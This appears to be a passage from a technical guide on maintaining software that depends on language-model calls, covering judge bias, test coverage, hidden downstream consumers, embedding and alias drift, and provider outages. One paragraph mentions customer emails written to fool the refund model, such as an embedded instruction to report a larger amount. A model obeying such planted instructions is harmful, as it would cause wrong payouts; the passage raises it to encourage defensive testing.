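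A judge used to compare two versions may also be stricter with one version's answers than with the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying a single correction to both can then make the worse version look better when the two are close.

Reports that judges agree with people need the same care, because agreement depends on which people the judge is compared with. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. Narayanan's *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each group's combined scores were reliable.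 The shop should therefore check its judge against the people whose decisions count under the contract, such as the head of customer service.

Judges' verdicts can also depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked eight models to choose the better of two answers. Swapping the order changed the verdict of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, in 14.7% of cases, and that of the weakest judge in 32%. Choosing between two free-text answers is probably harder than checking a refund record, and the study didn't include the strongest commercial models.

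Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped little, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. One small model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. A refund reader and a judge may therefore misread the same email even if they come from different companies.

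The judge is also a model call, so its provider can change or retire it. A product's score could then fall even though the product hasn't changed. To catch this, the shop can save a few hundred emails and records with staff labels, and rerun the judge on them before each test. If it has to switch judges, it should score the old answers again with the new one. Otherwise it can't tell whether a score changed because of the refund reader or the judge.

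### What the tests leave out

Programmers measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary code by its coverage, often the share of lines the tests run. The 600-line parser might have 90% coverage, and a programmer could see which rules still had no test. The model call may be a single line, so a test with one email about a kettle gives it 100% coverage. Researchers have proposed alternatives, but there is no agreed measure of how much of the range of possible emails a test set covers.

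Coverage is still a useful measure for code that handles a model's output, and developers could test this code much better. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used agents. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of the lines that depended on a model's output. When the researchers inserted small faults into that code, the tests caught only 33.6% of them. Code that handled a fixed list of values generally had better tests than code that handled open-ended ones. A tool the researchers built to write more tests found 88 previously unknown bugs.

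Grouping emails by risk is the closest substitute for coverage of the inputs, but people can only create groups they think of. Nobody at the shop would have created one for emails about a product it doesn't sell yet. A random sample of past emails includes kinds that nobody thought of, in proportion to how often they arrive, but not kinds that customers haven't sent yet.

A measured error rate also holds only if future emails resemble the sample. This condition fails when somebody writes an email to fool the model, perhaps by including an instruction to report a larger amount. If such an email works, its author can send it a hundred times, and the 1% error rate measured on ordinary customers' emails doesn't predict how often it will succeed. The shop has to write its own attacks and test the model against them separately. Dai and colleagues found tests for such attacks in only 8 of their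 157 projects.

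## Finding everything that depends on the output

A new version of the refund reader can pass every test and still break a system that uses its records, because the tests cover only the reader. The shop's contract lists three such systems, but there may be others that nobody mentioned to the owner.

### Undeclared consumers

A consumer is any program, model, report or person that uses a component's output. Sculley and colleagues call a consumer undeclared if it uses a model's output without the owner's knowledge. This usually happens because one team writes a model's predictions to a file or log and other teams find it convenient to read them, especially near a deadline.

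Other teams would be tempted to use the refund reader's records. A warehouse manager might copy each day's DAMAGED records into a spreadsheet to see which products need more padding. A programmer in customer service might use the reason code to choose an automatic reply. Neither would have to change the reader, so its owner would see nothing unusual.

Sculley and colleagues describe such consumers as "expensive at best and dangerous at worst", because any change to the model, even an improvement, can affect them. They can also create unintended feedback loops. Suppose the reader wrongly labels an email about a crushed parcel as LATE, and the customer gets an automatic reply apologising for the delay. If the customer writes back with the apology quoted underneath, the new email mentions a delay, so the reader is more likely to return LATE again.

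### Hyrum's law

Even a consumer on the owner's list may rely on things the contract doesn't promise. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. It is a rule of thumb from years of changing widely used code, and nobody derived it from measurements, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. If each consumer independently has a 2% chance of relying on a particular quirk, the chance that at least one of n consumers does is

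1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 6% for 3 consumers and 87% for 100.

The refund reader offers them plenty of quirks:

| Behaviour | How somebody might rely on it | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A script counts refusals by searching the log for "I'm unable to" | A new model writes "I can't", and the count falls to zero |
| Field order | The warehouse spreadsheet splits each record at the commas and takes the fourth piece as the reason | The owner moves the reason to the front |
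| Length | A database column holds reason codes of up to eight letters, enough for DAMAGED | The owner adds WRONG_ITEM, and the database cuts it short |
| Typical mistakes | An analyst knows that the reader misses some late parcels, and adds 10% to the monthly count | The reader stops missing them |
| Confidence | The log includes a confidence value that the model writes for debugging, and customer service reviews every record below 90 | A new model writes 95 for nearly everything, and the reviews stop |

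The contract doesn't rule out any of these changes, but they still cause trouble for the warehouse manager. The owner can prevent some of it by varying whatever the contract leaves open. If code shuffles the field order in every record, a program that relies on the order fails on its first day, while its author is still working on it. This method can't stop programs from relying on typical mistakes, since nobody would add errors to the records on purpose.

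### Correction cascades

The fraud score had accidentally come to depend on the old reader filing vague emails under OTHER. Sculley and colleagues also describe a deliberate kind of dependence, the correction cascade, in which a team builds a second model that takes the first model's output and learns a small correction to it. Other teams may then add their own corrections on top of the second model.

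Suppose 600 customers a month ask for the price of an item plus 5 euros for postage, and the reader leaves out the postage in 540 of these emails. That is 0.18% of the month's 300,000 emails, within the contract's 0.2% limit for wrong amounts, so the owner may never investigate. A programmer on the payments team notices and writes a script that adds 5 euros to the refund whenever an email contains the word "postage", which only those 600 emails do. The script fixes 540 refunds and makes the other 60 too large.

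The owner then improves the prompt, and the reader includes the postage in 570 of the 600 emails. The number of wrong refunds now depends on both components:

| Wrong refunds a month | With the script | Without the script |
|---|---|---|
| Old reader | 60 | 540 |
| New reader | 570 | 30 |

If the owner installs the better reader and nobody removes the script, wrong refunds rise from 60 to 570 a month, and the shop overpays by 2,850 euros. The check against the order doesn't catch this if the customers also bought other things, because each refund is still less than the customer paid. If the payments team removes its script first, wrong refunds rise to 540. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, since improving either part alone makes the whole worse. The two teams have to make both changes together, and they can do that only if the owner knows about the script.

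Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the first model the information it needs to make the correction itself, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model for the second task. In the shop's case, the payments programmer should have reported the missing postage to the owner, who could have added a sentence to the prompt and rerun the tests.

### Stored embeddings

Some dependants stop working when a model changes, even though they never read a new record. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The shop's staff might use embeddings to find earlier complaints like the one they are reading. A program computes and stores an embedding for every old email. To search, it computes one for the new email and looks for the closest stored ones.

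The numbers have meaning only in relation to others from the same model. Suppose the old model stored a complaint about a cracked kettle as (0.8, 0.2) and one about a late parcel as (0.2, 0.8). The new model encodes an email about a broken kettle as (0.1, 0.9). If the program measures similarity by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, it gets

cracked kettle: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

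late parcel: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

so staff looking for broken kettles see late parcels, and no error appears. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the problem is the same. GitLab's *Fix embeddigns model version and force regeneration* records a real case. GitLab's software had requested embeddings without fixing the model version, ended up with incompatible sets, and returned worse results. The remedy was to fix the version and compute all the embeddings again.

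Researchers have looked for ways to avoid that work. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) trains a small function g to translate a new model's embedding of a query q into the old model's numbers:

g(f_new(q)) ≈ f_old(q)

The old embeddings can then stay in use. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that people usually compare such adapters with the new model, but should also compare them with the old one. In one of their tests, the old model put 83% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new model put 88%. An adapter would need about 95% of the new model's score to match the old model. The best of five types reached 64%, so the shop would have done better not to upgrade. Across their tests, adapters beat the old model only when both models came from the same family, and then by too little to matter.

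Another method uses the old embeddings to find candidates and computes new embeddings only for those. It nearly matched the new model's quality after re-encoding about a quarter of the documents. But Zhao and colleagues also show that this only delays the work, because the shop can't retire the old embeddings until it has re-encoded every document.

The provider may also decide when the shop has to change models. In *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* (2025), Google scheduled two older embedding models to end in August 2025 and January 2026. The shop needs the original texts to recompute its embeddings. If it deletes old emails for privacy reasons and keeps only their embeddings, it can't move them to a new model.

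### Thresholds on old scores

Perspective API is a free service that scores how toxic a text is, from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Many of its users turned the score into a decision by picking a threshold. For example, Discourse, a program for running online forums, had a plugin that let administrators choose the scores at which it warned a user or alerted a moderator.

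A fixed threshold can flag different texts when the model behind the scores changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 texts for testing language models, whose creators had published Perspective's toxicity scores for the texts in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts with Perspective in February 2023, the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper reports 49%, which doesn't match its own counts). A program with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore have flagged about half as many texts, although nobody had changed the program or the texts.

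Published comparisons changed too. HELM, a public benchmark, had stored toxicity results for 37 language models and added new models over time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old outputs, only about six months after HELM began, 13 models got a different result on the main toxicity measure, which changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

Jigsaw announced some updates to Perspective API, but it had warned users that it couldn't announce them all. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, add that callers couldn't choose a fixed version. The API also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention.

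Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other systems, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. Their count misses forums and companies that published nothing. Jigsaw had a list of people who applied for access, but that list couldn't include people who downloaded RealToxicityPrompts and used the scores in it without calling the service.

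According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to a replacement. Stored scores will remain in use after the closure. Discourse, for example, could score existing posts and store the results with them, but nobody will be able to score those posts again to check whether an old threshold still makes sense. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts, so people can at least compare a replacement with the original.

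### Training data and vendors' products

A model's output can also become training data. If somebody at the shop trained a small classifier on a year of the reader's records, it would learn from about 36,500 wrong ones. Correcting the reader wouldn't correct the classifier. (A model fine-tuned from a provider's model also depends on it in a more direct way, and usually stops working when the provider retires the original.)

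Researchers used Perspective's scores to label and filter training data, then used Perspective again to grade the models they had trained. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could score well, because Perspective would make the same mistakes when grading it.

Developers of language models often can't list everything their training data came from. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a tool that traces these sources through papers, code and documentation. It found evidence for 1,060 dependencies across four well-documented model releases, including some the developers didn't know about. The paper on one model, DR Tulu, names OpenAI models as the source of its training data. But an appendix mentions data from another program, ScholarQA, whose code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. This strongly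 suggests that Claude wrote some of the data, though someone could have changed the default.

Vendors' products are harder to trace because the customer can't see the code. The shop's help-desk software might call a model to summarise complaints, and its courier might use one to assess damage claims. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on software supply chains said companies put models into products without many users knowing. The shop can ask each vendor which models it uses, what it uses them for, and whether it will announce changes. It should also ask which provider runs them, since one provider's failure could stop several products at once.

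### The Cloudflare outage

A model also depends on whatever produces its input. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Customers can write rules that block requests based on that score. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. A database query produced a new file every few minutes.

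On November 18, 2025, an engineer's change to the database's permissions broke this arrangement. Cloudflare (2025) describes what happened:

1. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began letting database users see details of some underlying tables that they could already access.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns without naming a database. It had always received one set, but now it received duplicates from the underlying tables too.
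3. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software allowed at most 200. The new file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which alone wouldn't take 60 features past 200.)
4. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors.

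Engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also happened to go down. The network kept recovering and failing because only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files alternated. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an old file, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06.

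Nobody had changed the model, but the database had become more accurate about what its users could access, and the query relied on the old, incomplete results, as Hyrum's law predicts. The failure then spread to services with no obvious connection to bots. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, for instance, because the login page used another service that had failed.

The error pages were obvious, but the scores of zero were a silent failure, and customers' rules would have acted on them. Afterwards, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input.

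### How to search

The owner of the refund reader could look for its consumers like this:

1. Search the code, including scheduled jobs, reports and spreadsheets. Useful search terms are the model's name, the provider's address, the reader's field names, and the names of the files and tables that hold its records.
2. Check network and database logs to see what calls the model and what reads its records. The logs have to cover a long period. A week of logs has only a 23% chance of including a job that runs once every 30 days, and an 8% chance of including one that runs every 90.
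3. Give each consumer its own key, a secret code that identifies it when it requests records. With one shared key, the logs show how many records somebody read, but not who read them.
4. Require registration before issuing a key. Each consumer names a person to contact, the fields it uses, any thresholds or corrections it applies, and any copies it keeps. If keys expire after a year, somebody has to confirm that the entry is still true.
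5. Follow the copies. The owner asks each registered consumer who uses its own output, because keys don't reveal anybody who gets the records second-hand.
6. Write the results into an inventory, and check it before every change to the reader.

Sculley and colleagues doubt that a team can easily detect undeclared consumers unless the system already restricts access. They also describe a tool at Google that let engineers label data sources and features, then automatically checked that every dependency had a label. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but tools that do the same for data are much rarer.

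### Withholding the output

The owner can also stop supplying records for a short time and see who complains. Google's engineers did something similar with Chubby, an internal service that many other systems used. If Chubby had been too reliable in a given quarter, they took it down on purpose, so that teams found out early if they couldn't manage without it.

For the refund reader, a one-hour pause would delay about 420 emails. The shop should queue them and process them afterwards so customers still get their refunds. It should also tell the known users in advance, run the test while staff are at work, and start with a single key or a small share of the records.

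Even so, the test can do harm. A badly written consumer may treat a missing reason as OTHER, so the fraud score could flag honest customers, and nobody would complain until later. During the test, the reader should return a clear error, never an empty record. Engineers can also misjudge what is safe to switch off. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching change that engineers were fairly sure was harmless but that crippled YouTube for 13 minutes. Google recommends making such changes gradually, with a simple way to reverse them immediately. The owner shouldn't run this test on the live system if a missing record could injure somebody, as it might in a hospital.

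An hour without complaints doesn't prove that the list of dependents is complete, because neither a monthly report nor a classifier trained on last year's records would show a problem that quickly.

### How complete inventories are

Many organisations keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds models, their versions, training data and licences. It normally records what a system is made of, not who uses its output. But if every system at the shop had one that listed its inputs, the owner could search the lists for the refund reader to find the systems that use it.

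In the largest study of these inventories, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated them for 97,940 public models and found an average completeness score of 54 out of 100. The inventories contained about a fifth of the fields on topics such as limitations and evaluation, and 39% listed at least one dataset. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that such studies use the generators' own measures of completeness, and the generators mostly copy what a model's publisher wrote. The tool Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used also needs a model's name as input, so it can't find a model that nobody has reported.

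Other tools have similar limits. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes an industrial trial in which automatic collection filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. *AIGen* (2026) uses a language model to help write the entries, and 91% of its 124 fields were rated good or perfect, with occasional invented text. But the test covered only eight projects, and the researchers had first added tracking software to them.

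Two studies come closer to measuring what an inventory would miss. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that used downloadable models and found that only 21.2% documented those models anywhere outside the code. An inventory based on documentation would miss most of the rest. Adhikesaven and colleagues gave four general AI tools a single prompt asking for the dependencies of the same four releases. The tools found between 171 and 314 dependencies, compared with ModSleuth's 1,060. ModSleuth's advantage came from the larger releases, and on DR Tulu one of the general tools found slightly more. Nobody knows the true total, and the researchers spent many hours tracing a single model by hand without completing the list.

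None of these studies measured what share of a company's model calls, or of the consumers of their output, an inventory finds. The shop can make a rough estimate of its own by comparing two searches. Suppose the code search finds 12 consumers, the logs show 10, and 8 appear in both. The logs therefore caught 8 of the 12 that the code search found. If they caught the same share of all consumers, the total is

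12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two searches together found 14 different consumers, so about one is still missing. This estimate assumes that when one search misses a consumer, the other is no less likely to find it. The warehouse manager's spreadsheet probably breaks that assumption. If a colleague emails the manager a copy of the records each morning, the spreadsheet appears in neither search, and the true total is higher than 15.

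## How behaviour changes while the interface stays the same

The refund reader is also a consumer, because it uses the output of the provider's model. The provider doesn't know that the shop's fraud score depends on how often the reader returns OTHER, just as the reader's owner didn't know about the warehouse manager's spreadsheet. The provider can therefore break the fraud score by improving the model.

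Silent drift is a change in how a model call behaves when the caller's code has not changed and no notice has reached the caller. It can come from a change to the model that a name refers to, to the system that serves the model, or to a harness that somebody else maintains. The request looks the same as before and the reply usually has the same fields, so the program keeps running.

### A dated name that moved

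In spring 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro named gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. Many developers assumed from the date that this name referred to a fixed snapshot. In early May, Google released a newer version, 05-06, and began routing requests for 03-25 to it.

Google did mention the change in its launch post. A 2025 question on its developer forum, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?*, quotes the post as saying that the old name "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". But a team that didn't read launch posts got no warning, and its requests kept succeeding. The clearest sign of the change was the model version field in the response, which read 05-06.

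The main protest was another forum thread, H_Express's *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025). H_Express accepted that Google could change preview models without notice, but argued that a date in a model's name implies to developers that the model is fixed. Others replied that Google had warned against using previews in production. The warning protects Google, but the date serves no purpose if the model can still change.

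One developer in the thread would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an outage is obvious, while a changed model can take hours to diagnose. Another had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code before noticing the version field. This is the strongest argument against redirecting a name for a program like the refund reader, which sends failed requests to staff but not changed answers that look normal.

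Some programs broke for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. A developer posted the token counts from a failed request, with 8,920 tokens in the prompt and 17,112 in total:

17,112 − 8,920 = 8,192

The program had set a limit on the model's output. The new model apparently reasoned for longer, and its reasoning counted towards the limit, so a limit that had suited the old model now cut the answer short. Another developer's requests went from taking 20 seconds to taking more than five minutes.

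The old name also referred to two different models for a while. Developers in the same thread found that Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models, still served the original 03-25. They fixed the seed, set the temperature to zero, and compared the texts, token probabilities and token counts. On Vertex AI, the 03-25 preview gave completely different results from 05-06 but identical results to an experimental version of 03-25. The identical results are better evidence than the different ones, because a single model can give different answers even at temperature zero.

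According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days. One poster reported second-hand that Logan Kilpatrick, who wrote Google's launch post, said the next release would "close the gaps" between 05-06 and 03-25. The poster read this as an admission that the newer model was worse. After Google released the next version in June, another developer complained that Google still hadn't explained whether anyone could rely on its model names.

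Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well. When a user asked *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a reply pointed to the change log and confirmed that requests for that version now went to gemini-2.5-pro. A team can't tell from the form of a model name whether it is a snapshot or an alias, so it has to find the provider's policy for that name, then compare the name it requested with the one in the response.

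### DeepSeek's redirections

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat as an ordinary alias. Its Chinese change log, *更新日志* (2026), shows the name moving to a new model eleven times between May 2024 and April 2026. The name pointed to one of those models, V3.1-Terminus, for a week.

Even a welcome update can affect a program that parses the model's replies. In May 2024, DeepSeek reported that a new version had raised the share of parseable JSON on its internal tests from 78% to 85%. Staff who handled the failures would have had about a third less work without knowing why.

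The name deepseek-v4-flash looks more like a snapshot because it includes a version number. It behaved like an alias too, as DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) and its later notices show:

| From | What ran under deepseek-v4-flash | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2026 | V4 Flash preview | |
| July 31, 2026 | V4 Flash, official release | The later stages of training; the architecture and size stayed the same |
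| September 10, 2026 | V4.1 Flash | A new architecture, with 552 billion parameters instead of 284 billion |

In October, DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash again without changing its name. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) notes that the updated model writes shorter answers. Yotta Labs, which sells access to models, advises anyone calling the old name to switch to the current one so that their logs match the model they use.

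DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would also send all requests for the larger deepseek-v4-pro model to V4.1 Flash, at the lower Flash prices, until V4.1 Pro was ready. In an email to customers, which lionkor (2026) posted as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, the company wrote that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro "across all key metrics".

DeepSeek's own benchmark results are mixed, as Yotta Labs points out. V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 on a software-engineering test, compared with 62.7 for V4 Pro. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 36.8 without tools, compared with 42.7 for V4 Pro. A program that relied on V4 Pro's knowledge could easily have got worse after switching to V4.1 Flash.

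DeepSeek went ahead with redirecting V4 Flash, but not V4 Pro. On September 11, it said it would keep serving V4 Pro after the deadline because of user demand, with unchanged billing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026).

Customers could object, but they had little time to test because the email arrived about four days before the deadline. If the shop had used V4 Pro, checking 3,000 records against the contract's error limit would have taken 50 hours of staff time, so several people would have had to stop their other work. The V4 Pro that customers kept was also only a month old. DeepSeek (2026) had replaced the preview with the official release in August and told developers that "Model names remain unchanged".

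### Faults in the serving system

A true snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the provider can still change the machines and software that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this went wrong in August and September 2025, when three bugs overlapped:

- Misrouting. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to the way Anthropic balanced its load made this more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.
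- Corrupted output. From August 25, a faulty configuration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Lost tokens. In late August, new code exposed a bug in the step that finds the most probable tokens. The step sometimes lost the best one.

The lost tokens are the most worrying of these for the refund reader. Suppose the model gives DAMAGED a probability of 90%, LATE 8% and OTHER 2%, and each code is a single token. If the software loses DAMAGED, it scales LATE up to 80% and OTHER to 20%. The reader then returns a valid record with the wrong reason, even though the model gave the right one a probability of 90%.

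In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero. They traced this to parts of the calculation that ran at different precisions and gave different results for which token was most probable. They added a workaround, which unintentionally hid a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of ranking tokens. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the hidden fault. It affected only certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear.

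About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to that same server, so some people had far more trouble than others. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs didn't affect those services. Two companies could use the same model at the same time and get different results because they had bought it from different sellers.

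Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem. The company blames noisy tests, the model's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to customers' conversations. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints on August 29 to the load-balancing change.

The small share of bad requests probably made detection harder too. Suppose the wrong servers raised the refund reader's error rate from 1% to 5%. The overall rate would then be

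0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% ≈ 1.03%

in early August, and

0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 5% = 1.64%

in the worst hour. To have an 80% chance of noticing the first increase, the shop would have to compare two samples of about 1.5 million emails each. For the second, about 5,000 each would do, but the reader receives only about 420 emails an hour. (The next section covers better ways to detect such changes.)

Even the repair changed the model's behaviour slightly. Anthropic switched to an exact method of ranking tokens and said that, in rare cases, callers might benefit from adjusting top_p. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where they would have a better chance of catching a routing error.

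### Changes to the harness

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 came from three harness changes, not from the model or the serving system. The changes overlapped, and Anthropic had a reason for each:

| Change | In effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Long waits made the program look frozen |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions would resume faster and use fewer uncached tokens |
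| Length limits added to the standing instructions | April 16 to April 20 | The new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much |

Anthropic quantified only the 3% drop from the length limits. It said the lower effort did slightly worse in its tests, but not by how much, and gave no measurement for the bug. Those two changes could have mattered more to the people they affected.

The bug in the second change shows how a harness can make a model's work worse without any change to the model. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept editing code without a record of why it had made earlier edits. Each deletion also stopped the server from reusing cached work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

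The bug got through code reviews by people and AI, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the public version.

The API was unaffected, so the refund reader would have been safe unless the programmer had built it on Anthropic's kit for agents.

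Anthropic told Claude Code users about the lower default reasoning effort in an in-app message, and most of them kept the new setting. When software calls a model automatically, nobody is there to read such a message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) quotes a user who similarly said that people notice a bad answer while working with an agent, but that in an automated pipeline the damage may appear only several tasks later.

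### Early measurements of changing services

Researchers found such changes well before ChatGPT. *Losing Confidence in Quality* (Cummaudo et al., 2019) tested three commercial image-recognition services over 11 months. The services' responses changed during that time, and their documentation didn't make this risk clear to developers.

*How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) tested services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in 2020 and 2021, and found significant changes in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Some services had become less accurate. The related *HAPI* project (2022) collected more than 1.7 million examples of inputs and outputs from commercial services for tasks such as tagging images, recognising speech and analysing text.

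Those services mostly returned something easy to score, such as a label. A language model can give the same answer in many forms, so a measured change may depend on how the researchers score the answers.

This caused a dispute over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), also by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks submitted programs. The researchers submitted each reply exactly as the model wrote it and called the code "directly executable" if LeetCode accepted it. GPT-4's share of directly executable replies fell from 52% (26 replies) in March to 10% (5 replies) in June.

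Critics noticed that the June version usually put three backquotes before and after its code. These marks make code display neatly in a chat window but aren't valid Python. LeetCode accepted 35 of the 50 June replies (70%) once the marks were removed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of ability.

The fall from 26 to 5 is far too large to be chance. The rise from 26 to 35 is less certain, because it is just under two standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. The test is therefore good evidence that the format changed but only weak evidence that the code improved.

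Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised a test of whether models could identify prime numbers. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model that merely switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have lost nearly all its ability. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime and still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed many of the changes partly to GPT-4 following instructions less well.

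Both sides of the LeetCode dispute matter to a team that maintains a program that runs the model's code. A Python interpreter stops at the formatting marks, so the program fails even if the code between them is correct. Its users would have experienced something close to the fall from 52% to 10%. But the team also needs to know the cause, because a line of code that removes the marks would solve the problem, while switching to another model would take much longer and might lose a real improvement.

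The refund reader could fail in the same way if it ran without an enforced schema. If a new version put marks around every JSON record, the shop's parser would reject each day's 10,000 emails, and staff would need 167 hours to read them. Somebody would notice that within minutes, but a version that kept the format and confused LATE with DAMAGED could go unnoticed for months. The shop should therefore measure valid format and correct content separately, because a single score can't show which changed.

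The study also compared two versions that OpenAI had named and released separately. It shows what could happen to a program when OpenAI moved an alias from one version to the other, but not that a snapshot changed while keeping the same name.

### Users' impressions of decline

The version field in Gemini's responses proves that Google redirected requests, and the token counts show why one program's request failed. A post saying that the new model "feels dumber" is much weaker evidence. Forum users also disagreed about the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One found it better than the 03-25 version in early tests, while another found that it lost important details when summarising legal texts. Both could be right, since they used it for different work.

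A decline can also come from a setting that no longer suits the model. One developer in the Gemini thread was disappointed by the new version's results on a set of coding tests. After the developer lowered the temperature to 0.5, the model did very well.

Chance alone produces complaints when a service has many users. Suppose 100,000 people each make 20 requests a day, and 1% of answers are wrong, independently of each other. On an average day, about 100 of them get three or more wrong answers. Each of these people could reasonably suspect that the model has got worse, although it has not changed.

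Still, dismissing such complaints would be a mistake. Users noticed both of Anthropic's problems before the company could explain them, and in both cases Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

Users were less reliable about causes. Some suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save money. Anthropic denied in its 2025 postmortem that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The bugs it described there are a more specific explanation for that summer's complaints, though outsiders can't check the company's intentions. In 2026, Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately chosen a default that scored slightly lower in its own tests to increase speed and reduce usage. Both statements can be true if "models" excludes product settings, but a customer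 who gets worse answers may not care about the distinction.

Careful counts by users are stronger evidence of changed behaviour than impressions, but weaker than a controlled test. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had become more likely to edit code before researching it. This fits the causes Anthropic later identified, but such logs can't easily separate a change in the agent from a change in the work people gave it. Running the same tasks on both versions would separate the two.

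### Why providers keep changing models

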